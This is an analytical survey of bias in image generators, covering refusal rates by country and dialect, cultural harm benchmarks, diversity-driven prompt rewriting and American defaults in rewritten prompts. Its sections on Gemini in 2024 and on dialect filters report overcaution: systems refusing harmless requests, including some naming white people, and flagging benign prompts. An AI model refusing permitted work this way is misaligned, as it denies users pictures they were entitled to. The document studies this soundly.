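Refusals that seem to be about a nationality may be about a topic. For their audit of prompt rewriting, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 everyday prompts, 20 in each of 14 subject areas, and requested each one for 31 pairings of a language and a country or territory. Almost all the prompts DALL·E 3 refused were about politics, and how often it refused them depended on the country or territory.

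| Political prompts about | Refused by DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| China, in Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking contexts | under 17% |

These percentages are probably shares of pictures, not prompts, because 72% of 20 prompts isn't a whole number and the researchers asked DALL·E 3 for five pictures per prompt. They collected the DALL·E 3 data in January 2025. In April 2026 they tested GPT Image 1.5, which refused at most 20% of the prompts in any subject area. Its refusals were spread across policing and crime, immigration and politics, with no major difference between countries.

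The language changes along with the country in this design, so a filter that handles Chinese or Russian text badly could produce the same pattern as one that reacts to China or Russia. The audit includes Ukraine in both Ukrainian and Russian, and India in both English and Hindi. Comparing refusals within those pairs would partly separate the two explanations. DALL·E 3 may also have been set up to avoid pictures of real politicians, which would matter more for countries where one leader dominates the news. None of these explanations requires that the system penalize prompts for naming Chinese or Russian people, and outside politics DALL·E 3 rarely refused prompts that named China or Russia.

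The rates also depend on how many times the researchers retried each prompt. They tried each of five DALL·E 3 pictures up to five times, so a prompt counted as blocked only after 25 refusals. A prompt that DALL·E 3 refused 80% of the time would still have a 99.6% chance of producing at least one picture. By this standard, DALL·E 3 blocked 152 of its 8,960 prompts (1.7%). GPT Image 1.5, with five attempts per prompt, blocked 105 (1.2%). Imagen 4 eventually produced a picture for every prompt, though it may have refused some attempts. A user who tries only once could see considerably more refusals from any of these systems.

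Rege and colleagues found an even larger gap between topics. They asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of 50 subjects in each of six cultural categories, with four wordings per subject and four attempts per wording, or 800 requests per category. DALL·E 3 produced 97.6% of the requested pictures of food and 33.5% of the requested pictures of people.

| Category | Produced by DALL·E 3 | Produced by Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
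|---|---|---|
| Food | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Fashion | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| Celebrations | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Architecture | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| Art | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| People | 33.5% | 98.8% |

The 50 "people" are famous individuals, such as actors, politicians and athletes, and every prompt gave the person's name. The refusals in this category most likely reflect a rule against pictures of real people, not a refusal to draw ethnic groups. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which checks only the finished picture, produced nearly all of the requested pictures.

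The same data could still be used to check whether refusals differ between groups. The famous people come from several regions, and half of the prompt wordings also named the region. If DALL·E 3 refused a Nigerian musician more often than an equally famous American one, or refused a name more often when the prompt included the country, that would be evidence of unequal treatment. Rege and colleagues didn't break down the refusals this way.

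### The dialect of the request

A prompt's dialect can reveal the writer's group without naming it. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how dialect affects prompt filters. They turned 2,400 captions of everyday photographs into harmless prompts and had a language model rewrite each one in five varieties of English. The table gives the share of these prompts that each of two open filters wrongly flagged. NSFW-T is a trained classifier, and LatentGuard compares the prompt with stored harmful concepts, much as an output filter does with a picture.

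| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% |

NSFW-T gave one prompt about a boy doing a skateboard trick a risk score of 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. But it flagged Jamaican English less often than standard English, and the two filters gave different results for Chicano English.

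To control for unfamiliar spelling, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP's representation of the text had moved as far as it did with the dialect. These errors changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point on average. NSFW-T was therefore reacting to something specific in African American and Chicano English, not just to unusual-looking text.

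The training data is a likely cause. When Kim and colleagues trained the same type of classifier only on standard English, its false alarm rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. Replacing 1% of the training prompts with dialect prompts reduced the difference to 0.1 points. The difference would probably be harder to reduce for real prompts, because the test prompts came from the same automatic translation as the training prompts, and the retrained classifiers got nearly all of them right.

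The results may also not apply to commercial products. OpenAI's moderation service, the closest thing to one in the study, flagged no more than 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety.

### Harm that filters miss

A low refusal rate isn't always good for the group concerned, because a filter may also let through pictures that insult it. A gesture or political symbol can look ordinary to most viewers but offend people who know its meaning. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts based on such meanings, covering six world regions. Each meaning is documented in at least two independent sources, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that the prompt is harmful there.

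A language model then rated how harmful each scene was from 0 to 10, once without cultural instructions and once in the role of an anthropologist from the region. Its ratings averaged 0.82 points lower without the role. On 2,648 control prompts, whose harm is obvious anywhere, the two sets of ratings were about the same, so the role didn't simply raise every score. Jang and colleagues report that moderation systems already in use also underrate harm that is specific to a culture.

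The gap was largest for political, hateful and religious content, but the benchmark has no control prompts for politics or religion. Telling the model to look for cultural meaning, or warning it against inflated scores, suppressed the effect. The first result is encouraging because it suggests that the model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it unprompted. The second leaves open the possibility that the anthropologist role inflated some of the ratings. We also can't work out from an average difference of 0.82 points how many more pictures a filter would block.

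Ignoring culture can also make a filter too strict. On an older set of test questions, the model's harm scores for health advice requests averaged 6.8 without a role and between 3.2 and 4.1 in three regional roles.

The two kinds of error are hard to reduce together. If a developer makes a filter more sensitive to a religious symbol because some people use it as an insult, the filter may also block ordinary pictures of believers. To avoid this, the filter has to account for how the symbol is used as well as whether it is present.

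### A test that would isolate the identity word

Researchers have tested text classifiers on sentences that differ only in the group they name. None of the image audits does this on a large scale. Ungless and colleagues came closest, but they used ten templates and reported no refusal counts.

A better test would start with several hundred harmless prompts, such as "a smiling person reading on a train", and send each in four versions:

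- with no identity stated
- with a minority identity, such as "transgender"
- with the corresponding majority identity, such as "cisgender"
- with an unrelated adjective, such as "tall"

The last version would show whether any added word raises the risk of refusal, as the typing errors did in the dialect study. The majority version is necessary because systems may also refuse requests that name a majority, as Google's Gemini did in 2024 with some requests for white people. Some prompts should contain ambiguous but harmless verbs like "stroking", since a test without them could miss the combinations that lead to refusals. Every prompt should clearly describe a picture, so that if the system doesn't produce one, a misunderstanding is unlikely to be the reason.

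Researchers need to submit each version repeatedly, because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. They also need many different prompts, because five calls with one prompt mostly give information about that prompt. If they compared the versions as separate samples, they would need about 600 different prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 5%.

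Pairing each prompt with a version that adds the identity word makes the comparison more sensitive, because only pairs with different outcomes count. Suppose a system refuses 12 of 600 prompts without the word and 30 with it, including 8 that it refuses both ways. Then it refuses 22 prompts only with the word and 4 only without it. If the word made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 1,900.

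The researchers should also count refusals separately for the prompt filter, the language model and the output filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 requests of each type give these results:

| Stage that stopped the request | "Person" | "Transgender person" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 5 | 20 |
| Language model's refusal | 5 | 10 |
| Output filter | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 90 |

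The total triples, but most of the increase comes from the output filter. If 50 of the 60 blocked pictures were pornographic, the main fault would lie with the generator, which drew pornography in response to a harmless request. Relaxing the filter would then let that pornography through. If most of the 60 pictures were harmless, the filter would need correcting.

Outsiders can get only part of this information. Error messages sometimes identify the stage, as they did with DALL·E 2, but users can't see a picture that a company has blocked. The company can see it, and could publish the counts without revealing the filter's rules. Researchers can measure a publicly available filter's false alarms by running it on a fixed set of harmless photographs of different groups.

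The number of requests is manageable. Six hundred prompts in four versions, with five calls each, come to 12,000 requests per system, and Urman and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for up to 44,800 pictures.

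## What happens when the system adds identity words itself?

Adding identity words to a prompt can make the people in a generator's output more varied, but it is hard to know when to add them. A user may leave out race because any race would do, or because the time and place already determine it, and a system that checks only for missing words will treat both prompts the same way. This is probably why Google's Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers in February 2024. An identity word can also change more than the person's identity, whether the system or the user adds it.

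### DALL·E 2's correction

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a correction for DALL·E 2 to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied only when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the correction as without it.

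The 12-fold increase is hard to interpret without the starting share. That share can't have been above about 8.3% before the correction, since 12 times 8.3% is about 100%, but it could have risen from 0.5% to 6% or from 8% to 96%. Users also judged whether the people looked diverse, not whether they matched the world's population.

OpenAI didn't explain what the correction did to the prompt. The simplest design would add an identity word at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator draws women for 5% of "firefighter" prompts, and the system adds "female" to half of them. If the generator draws a woman whenever the prompt says "female", the share of women becomes 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%. If it does so only half the time and otherwise draws a man, the share is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%. The generator's default remains 5% in both cases, and it applies whenever the system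 fails to detect that a prompt is about a person.

### DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI gave this job to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 turned a vague request into a detailed prompt for the image model. In the same step, it removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in general terms. The people in early testers' pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe people more diversely.

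A language model can take more context into account than a fixed rule, but it made some odd mistakes. In one example from OpenAI, the model rewrote a prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace and placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

An added identity word can have side effects even when the prompt is about a person. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except for the word "Japanese". The word changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. In another example, a woman plays the violin beside a guitarist. Calling the guitarist "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, while "African" had no such effect on her. When the system adds an identity word, it turns an unmarked request into a marked one, so users can get scenery associated with an identity they never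 mentioned.

OpenAI also scored several designs on how closely the rewritten prompts followed the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions raised the score by about 3 points. A second rewrite would have added another 11 to 13, but it would also have made the system slower and more complex, so OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0.

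The launched version may have been too weak to change the defaults much. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison with 4o image generation, the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were still mostly white men. Across 20 attempts each, only 35% of the prompts produced more than one gender and 52% more than one race. Pictures of groups were somewhat more mixed, and the people in them were 61% men and 81% white. A chat model apparently passed the prompts to DALL·E 3 in this test, so the figures should reflect any rewriting it did, though OpenAI doesn't say which instructions the chat model had by then.

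### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini app generate images of people, using the Imagen 2 model. Users soon posted historically inaccurate pictures, including non-white Nazi soldiers and, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, Black Vikings. Google switched the feature off on 22 February.

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model gradually became more cautious than Google intended, until it refused some harmless prompts.

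The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" illustrates the first error. It describes a person without mentioning race or gender, so it meets the condition that OpenAI had published for DALL·E 2. A human illustrator would infer both from the date and the army. To do the same, a system has to check whether the context already implies these attributes, which requires some knowledge of history.

Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, by training the model further, or both. We would expect pictures like these if a rewriting step had added identity words, but Google's account doesn't confirm that one did.

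### Requests for white people

Gemini's refusals attracted as much anger as its images of soldiers. Gizmodo wrote of its "apparent refusal to generate images of white people". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described Gemini as often downplaying or even ignoring white people, and linked to a story whose headline said it refused to show them. A story on the site Value the Markets attributed the claim of anti-white bias to some social media users.

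Raghavan confirms part of this. He admits that Gemini refused some "very anodyne prompts", without saying which ones, and denies that Google wanted it to refuse to draw any particular group. He also gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should draw as asked, next to "a Black teacher in a classroom". He probably would not have chosen the first example if Gemini had been drawing white veterinarians reliably, so it is reasonable to believe that Gemini refused some requests because they named white people. How often this happened is unknown, because users tend to post the failures and none of these accounts compares the same request for different groups.

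The case shows how a default determines which group is marked. When a generator draws white people unasked, users rarely need the word "white". Once the system varies race by default, anyone who wants a white person has to say so, and the usually unmarked group becomes the marked one. Gemini may have learned to treat the word "white" as a warning sign, like the moderation systems that Proebsting and colleagues tested. Alternatively, a model instructed to show a range of people may have treated a request for a single race as a violation of those instructions. Google has published nothing that shows which explanation is correct.

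### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much adding a diversity instruction to historical prompts reduces a system's accuracy. They had GPT-4o list historical events and the kinds of people who took part, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present and which dominated. This produced 600 cases about race and 156 about gender. Two annotators checked a sample of 130 and found about 93% of the labels correct.

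For each case, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated the faces of representative participants, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier assigned each face to one of seven racial groups. The main accuracy score is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly shows or correctly leaves out. For example, a picture of the American Founding Fathers, who were all white, might show a white man, a Black man and an East Asian man. It correctly shows one group and correctly leaves out four, so it scores 5/7, or 71%, with a surplus of two groups.

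The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. A second diversity instruction, with different wording, had nearly the same effect on accuracy.

| Addition to the prompt | Groups correctly shown or left out | Average surplus of groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

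The instruction reduced accuracy by about eight percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, makes the effect seem larger. It averages four relative increases for DALL·E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and two of just over 300% for gender, where the starting value was only 5%. One of the two gender results also matches Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so the race results are more reliable.

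They also show that DALL·E 3 was inaccurate without any instruction. Its rewriting step may already have added identity words to the supposedly plain prompts, and the face classifier must have made some mistakes, which would add unintended groups. More variety didn't always reduce accuracy. The number of racial groups rose in 54.7% of the cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases.

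Asking a language model to reason step by step did not reliably fix the problem. In one example, the model correctly stated that only men had taken part in the event, but still planned how to include women because the instruction called for diversity. Giving it passages from Wikipedia worked better and made the pictures more accurate than they were with no diversity instruction. That result probably overstates how well the method works, because Wan and colleagues retrieved the passages with the same kind of search that had produced the correct answers. Still, it suggests that a system can keep a general diversity instruction if it first looks up who was there.

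### Standing instructions inside the generator

Some newer generators can add an identity without writing any new words. A language model processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) and passes its internal numbers to the part that draws. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compared four generators of this kind, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older text encoders. Each generator drew ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts. The bias score runs from 0, if every group appears equally often, to 1, if the same group always appears.

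The generators with language models had higher bias scores than those without, on prompts ranging from bare occupations to long descriptions. They also differ in training data and size, so this comparison can't show that the language model is responsible. Removing the system prompt is a better test, and it lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. By this measure, nearly all of the skew remains without system prompts, although the researchers describe the prompts' influence as strong.

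Their other evidence comes from turning the internal numbers back into text. The text often contained gendered words that the prompt lacked, and its demographic details matched the picture's 64% of the time. That much agreement could be coincidence. If the texts and pictures each depicted men 80% of the time, independently, they would agree on gender 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

The results are more useful for anyone who wants to write a better instruction. This table covers prompts that name only an occupation.

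| Change to the system | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more biased. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped. In one example that may explain why, the rewriter turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the setting but leaves the doctor's identity to the model's default. FairPro, which writes a new instruction for each prompt, worked best, but its bias scores were still much closer to 1 than to 0, and SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

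Naming one identity also increased the bias in attributes the prompt did not specify. A "female civil engineer", for example, was often a white woman with blonde hair. A rewriter that adds only "female" could therefore balance gender while making race less varied.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose now

OpenAI's fullest statement of policy is still its March 2025 document on 4o image generation. OpenAI wants the model to fill in details the user leaves open in varied ways that fit the context, without always choosing the most common group. It says there is no single correct balance, and that users can change the results through their settings or by naming attributes. The model should follow a named attribute even if this makes the picture historically inaccurate. OpenAI also planned to include more diverse examples in later training, which would change the default and make added identity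 words less necessary.

After the Gemini affair, OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, with prompts such as "the founding fathers". DALL·E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time and the 4o system 97%. Developers are most likely to have fixed famous cases like this, so these results don't conflict with the lower scores Wan and colleagues reported for less familiar events.

The racial mix of the individuals the 4o system drew matched no obvious standard. Most were white, 19% were Black, 5% were Latino, 5% were Middle Eastern, and only 4% combined were East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian. More than a third of humanity lives in India and China, so this mix was far from that of the world population, which OpenAI had named as its aim in 2022.

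OpenAI's later documents contain less detail. Its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no demographic results, but it describes a thinking mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing. This mode could look up who was at a historical event, much as Wan and colleagues' method does, or it could add new assumptions to the prompt. The September card for version 2.5 doesn't show which it does. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, so its most detailed disclosures about prompt rewriting concern discontinued products.

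Google reports no demographic results either. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialised teams tested the model for "representation", but not what they found. Two later documents, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), advertise "historically accurate scenes", which suggests that the company took the lesson of 2024 seriously.

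Google is more open about the rewriting step, at least with software developers. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that a language model adds detail to prompts for Imagen 4 unless the developer turns it off. The service returns the new wording only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so developers who write longer prompts can't check whether it added an identity. Google says the purpose is better pictures and doesn't mention diversity. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* warns that pictures may perpetuate stereotypes and tells customers to monitor them, which leaves much of the checking to people who can't see how the defaults arise.

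Google also adds words at an earlier stage. Its Gemini models captioned Imagen 4's training images so that Imagen would learn small details. If those captions mention race and gender evenly, they could weaken the reporting bias in captions from the web. But if Gemini calls a white man "a man" and a Black man "a Black man", its captions would reproduce that bias on a large scale. Google doesn't describe what the captions say about people.

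### Six policies for "a nurse in Lagos"

A system that fills in an open attribute needs a policy for choosing the value. "A nurse in Lagos" is a useful test because the prompt leaves gender open but makes one race far more likely than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the matching training pictures show women and 80% show Black people, since aid organisations post many photographs of their foreign staff. Suppose also that 85% of the nurses who actually work in Lagos are women and 99% are Black. Four of the policies would then give roughly these results in 20 pictures:

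| Policy | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the training data | 19 | 16 |
| Follow real-world shares | 17 | 20 |
| Balance two genders and seven racial groups | 10 | 3 |
| Follow real-world shares, with at least one man in every set of four | 14 | 20 |

**Following the data** spares the company from making its own demographic decisions, which appeals to people who distrust such decisions. But the data already reflect other people's decisions about whom to photograph and what to mention, and the company's filters change the data further. In this example, the policy would produce far too many foreign nurses for Lagos. Guidance could also raise the share of women from 95% to nearly 100%, so leaving everything to the model may not reproduce the data's proportions.

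Outsiders can check real-world shares, and they are the natural choice for a textbook or a news illustration. But for most combinations of job and place, nobody has reliable figures, and the prompt "a nurse" doesn't specify whether the relevant population is a city, a country or the world. Matching real-world shares also reproduces existing inequality. If few men become nurses partly because they never see male nurses, accurate pictures will help keep the number of male nurses low.

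Researchers often use equal shares for each group as a reference because they are easy to measure and prevent any group from disappearing. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* does this too, but concedes that the right distribution depends on context. For a prompt set in Lagos, equal shares would repeat Gemini's mistake of ignoring context. The shares also depend on an arbitrary list of groups. The seven groups divide Asia into several categories but have only one for Black people, and combining the East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian categories would raise each group's share from 14% to 20%.

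A system could instead vary the people within a set of pictures and let the user choose. OpenAI favours a measure of this kind, the share of prompts that produce more than one gender or race. Varying the set needs no exact target and distorts the shares only moderately. If 15% of pictures show a man, a set of four would contain no man 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time. Replacing one woman with a man in each of those sets would raise the men's share to 15% + 52%/4 = 28%. But this doesn't help someone who requests a single picture, and the developer still has to decide which attributes to vary, since varying race, for example, would put a foreign nurse in every set.

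The shorter the prompt, the more the user's context matters. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt vague prompts to the user's location, so that someone in Lagos who types "a nurse" would get a Nigerian nurse. Of the policies discussed here, only this one would make Nigerians the unmarked group for Nigerian users, which is a strong argument for it. But the location must not override the prompt, because a user in Oslo who asks for a nurse in Lagos doesn't want a Norwegian one. Location is also a poor guide to what a picture is for, and guessing the user's race from personal data would be intrusive. Outside audits would also be harder, because the same prompt would give different results in different places.

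Asking users is the most direct way to learn what they want. It works best when the answer matters and the request leaves few attributes open. A request for a picture of a nurse leaves open gender, age, build, uniform and much else, and most users would not tolerate a question about each. When software requests pictures automatically, there may be nobody to answer. A system could instead draw first and then offer changes. Several of Ungless and colleagues' respondents wanted something similar, asking to adjust the picture afterwards.

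The evidence supports combining these policies in a particular order. The system would first follow the user's words, then match the time and place, and vary only the traits that neither determines. For the nurse in Lagos, nearly every picture would show a Black nurse, and some of the nurses would be men. The second step is the weak point because it relies on the language model having accurate information about the place. If the model has learned a stereotype of Lagos, it will write that stereotype into the prompt.

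## Does prompt rewriting treat one culture as the default?

The three commercial systems that researchers have audited rewrite prompts that name no country most like prompts that name the United States. They add more local detail to prompts that name other countries, and for some countries the detail is much the same whatever the subject. The rewriting step probably didn't create the American default, because image models without one show it too. Rewriting most often reduces Switzerland and Finland to stock scenes, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western cultures.

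### The WORLDVIEW audit

The audit in which Urman and colleagues counted refusals uses a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the wording of its 280 everyday prompts to avoid presupposing a Western setting. Each prompt has a default version in English that names no place and 31 versions that name one, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts. Some places appear in more than one language, including Switzerland (German, French and Italian) and Finland (Finnish and Swedish).

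The researchers chose DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 because these systems return the rewritten prompt to software developers, so they could read what the rewriting step had added except where a system refused. DALL·E 3 gave "an opposition politician in Australia" the Sydney Opera House as a backdrop and a koala in the foreground. GPT Image put a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. Given "a couple" with no country, Imagen described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. That scene specifies a sexual orientation that people usually leave unsaid, though nothing in it is specifically American.

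### Distance from the default

The Contextual Markedness Score measures how much naming a country changes the rewritten text. A language model turns each rewrite into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score for one subject is:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewrite without a country, rewrite with the country)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. If the two rewrites of "a living room" have a similarity of 0.7, the score is 0.3. A country's score is the average over all the subjects.

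The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, between 0.24 and 0.35. Germany came next, then a broad group of European and East Asian countries. Finland in Finnish had the highest score, reaching 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The order was moderately similar across the systems. The length of the rewrites explained less than 0.1% of the variation in scores, so the score doesn't just measure how much text the system added.

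It is harder to say how close 0.21 is to the default, because two rewrites of the same prompt can differ even when it names no country. A system that rewrites "a couple" twice might choose a beach the first time and a café the second. Urman and colleagues don't report the typical distance between such rewrites. If it is about 0.2, the United States is practically indistinguishable from the default in the system with the lowest score. If it is 0.05, that system does distinguish the United States from the default, but less than it does other countries. The country's name probably also raises the score a little, since the researchers describe removing place names only for their second measure. Both problems affect every country, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual values.

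### The same details for every subject

The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, is meant to detect a narrow vocabulary that the system applies to every subject. The researchers listed the words that each system had inserted for a country, then gave each word a score that is high if the system inserts it often for that country and rarely for others. They combined two shares:

- Term prevalence is the share of the country's inserted vocabulary that counts as distinctive, meaning that the word's score is above the 75th percentile for that system.
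- Term spread is the share of prompts in which at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words appears.

The flattening score is the average of the two. Here is an invented example with two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words inserted | 400 | 600 |
| Distinctive words among them | 80 | 210 |
| Term prevalence | 20% | 35% |
| Prompts with a top-ten word | 238 of 280 | 154 of 280 |
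| Term spread | 85% | 55% |
| Flattening score | 0.525 | 0.45 |

The real results for Switzerland and Finland resemble those for Country A. The Swedish-language version for Finland reached 0.55 with GPT Image, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. In this Swiss and Nordic group, only 15% to 22% of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one top-ten word appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. For Finland, these words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the subject was advertising or politics. For Switzerland, they included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue".

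The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. The United States has its own stock vocabulary, such as "suburban", "skyscraper" and "baseball", but the systems used it more selectively.

The spread can be high even if no single word appears in most of the prompts. If each of the ten words appeared independently in a fifth of the prompts, at least one would appear in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of them. So most Finnish scenes may include something northern even if fewer than half have snow.

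The choice of average also affects the ranking. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but an ordinary average lets a high spread make up for a low prevalence. A geometric mean, the square root of the two shares' product, would be stricter. It gives Country A 0.41 and Country B 0.44, which reverses their order. Switzerland's place at the top may depend partly on this choice. Its high spread is still a useful finding without any averaging, because someone who wants a picture of a Swiss office has no reason to expect the Alps in it.

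### Western and non-Western countries

Urman and colleagues report that the systems mark "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts" far more heavily than the United States. "Non-Anglophone" fits the results better than "non-Western". Finland, which is Western by most definitions, has the highest markedness score. The Swiss and Nordic versions have the highest flattening scores, while the systems gave China, Ukraine and Romania words more closely tied to the subject of the prompt.

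Some Arabic-speaking countries are heavily marked but only moderately flattened, which would happen if a system added many local details and varied them by subject. Such details are not necessarily accurate. For Egypt, the most distinctive words in all three systems included "pyramid", and for Saudi Arabia they included "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe).

The cause may be that outsiders name a country more often than its residents do, as with photographs captioned "Egyptian", though nobody has tested this for rewriting. Travellers and other outsiders write much of the English text about Switzerland and Finland. China and Ukraine also appear in English-language news about many subjects, which would give a language model more to draw on. If so, how rewriting treats a country depends less on whether it is Western than on who writes about it in English and why.

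### What rewriting adds to the picture

Stereotyped wording matters less if the image model would have drawn the same stereotypes anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT Image's rewrites of them to two open image models with no rewriting step, Flux 2 Dev and SDXL Lightning, keeping all other settings the same. The prompts were in English and named the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers measured how far each description was from the one for the same subject when the prompt named no country. The table gives the median distances.

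| Country | Flux 2, original | Flux 2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |

Rewriting increased the distance in all eight comparisons, and only the increase for India in SDXL was not statistically significant. It also changed the content of Flux's pictures. The share of British pictures whose descriptions contained "union" and "jack" rose from 12% to 40%, and the share with rain rose from zero to 9%. The share of Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14%. Flux generated the pictures both with and without rewriting, so the rewriting must have caused these changes.

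However, some of the added distance has little to do with culture. Rewriting adds all kinds of detail, and any detail can move a picture away from the neutral one. With Flux, the typical increase in distance was largest for the United States, and with SDXL the words that became more common in Australian pictures included "sunset" and "horizon".

The flattening scores show a clearer difference between the countries. They rose by 52% (Flux) and 34% (SDXL) for the United Kingdom, but by only 1% and 7% for the United States. Several of the scores in this test are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers may have added the shares without halving the total, but that wouldn't affect the percentage increases.

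India is a partial exception because the image models already drew it in a stereotyped way. Flux drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative patterns on the ground) from the rewrites. With SDXL, unpaved ground appeared in 7% of the descriptions before rewriting and in none afterwards. Rewriting may have replaced an image of poverty with one of festivals and monuments.

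The table also shows that the United States was already closest to the neutral pictures when the models drew from the original prompts, a result the researchers don't emphasise. Rewriting didn't consistently strengthen this default. The gap between the United States and India shrank from 0.16 to 0.12 in Flux and from 0.17 to 0.13 in SDXL, while the smaller gap between the United States and the United Kingdom grew slightly.

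*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a similar default in five open image models, using English prompts for six countries. When a prompt named no country, the pictures most resembled those for the United States (similarity 0.892). Pictures of China and Korea were almost as similar to each other (0.888), so leaving out the country was not equivalent to naming the United States.

The effect of rewriting also depends on the rewriter. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) reports that rewriting designed to reduce bias made the pictures more diverse. In the causal test, one small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, wrote all of GPT Image's rewrites, so a different model might have added fewer or different clichés.

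### Country or language?

As with the refusals, the language usually changes with the country, because the neutral prompts are in English and 27 of the 31 pairings are not. More than half of GPT Image's rewrites were also in other languages, and the researchers had to machine-translate them into English before comparing them. DALL·E 3 and Imagen always returned English, and their rankings were broadly similar, so these translations can't explain the main pattern.

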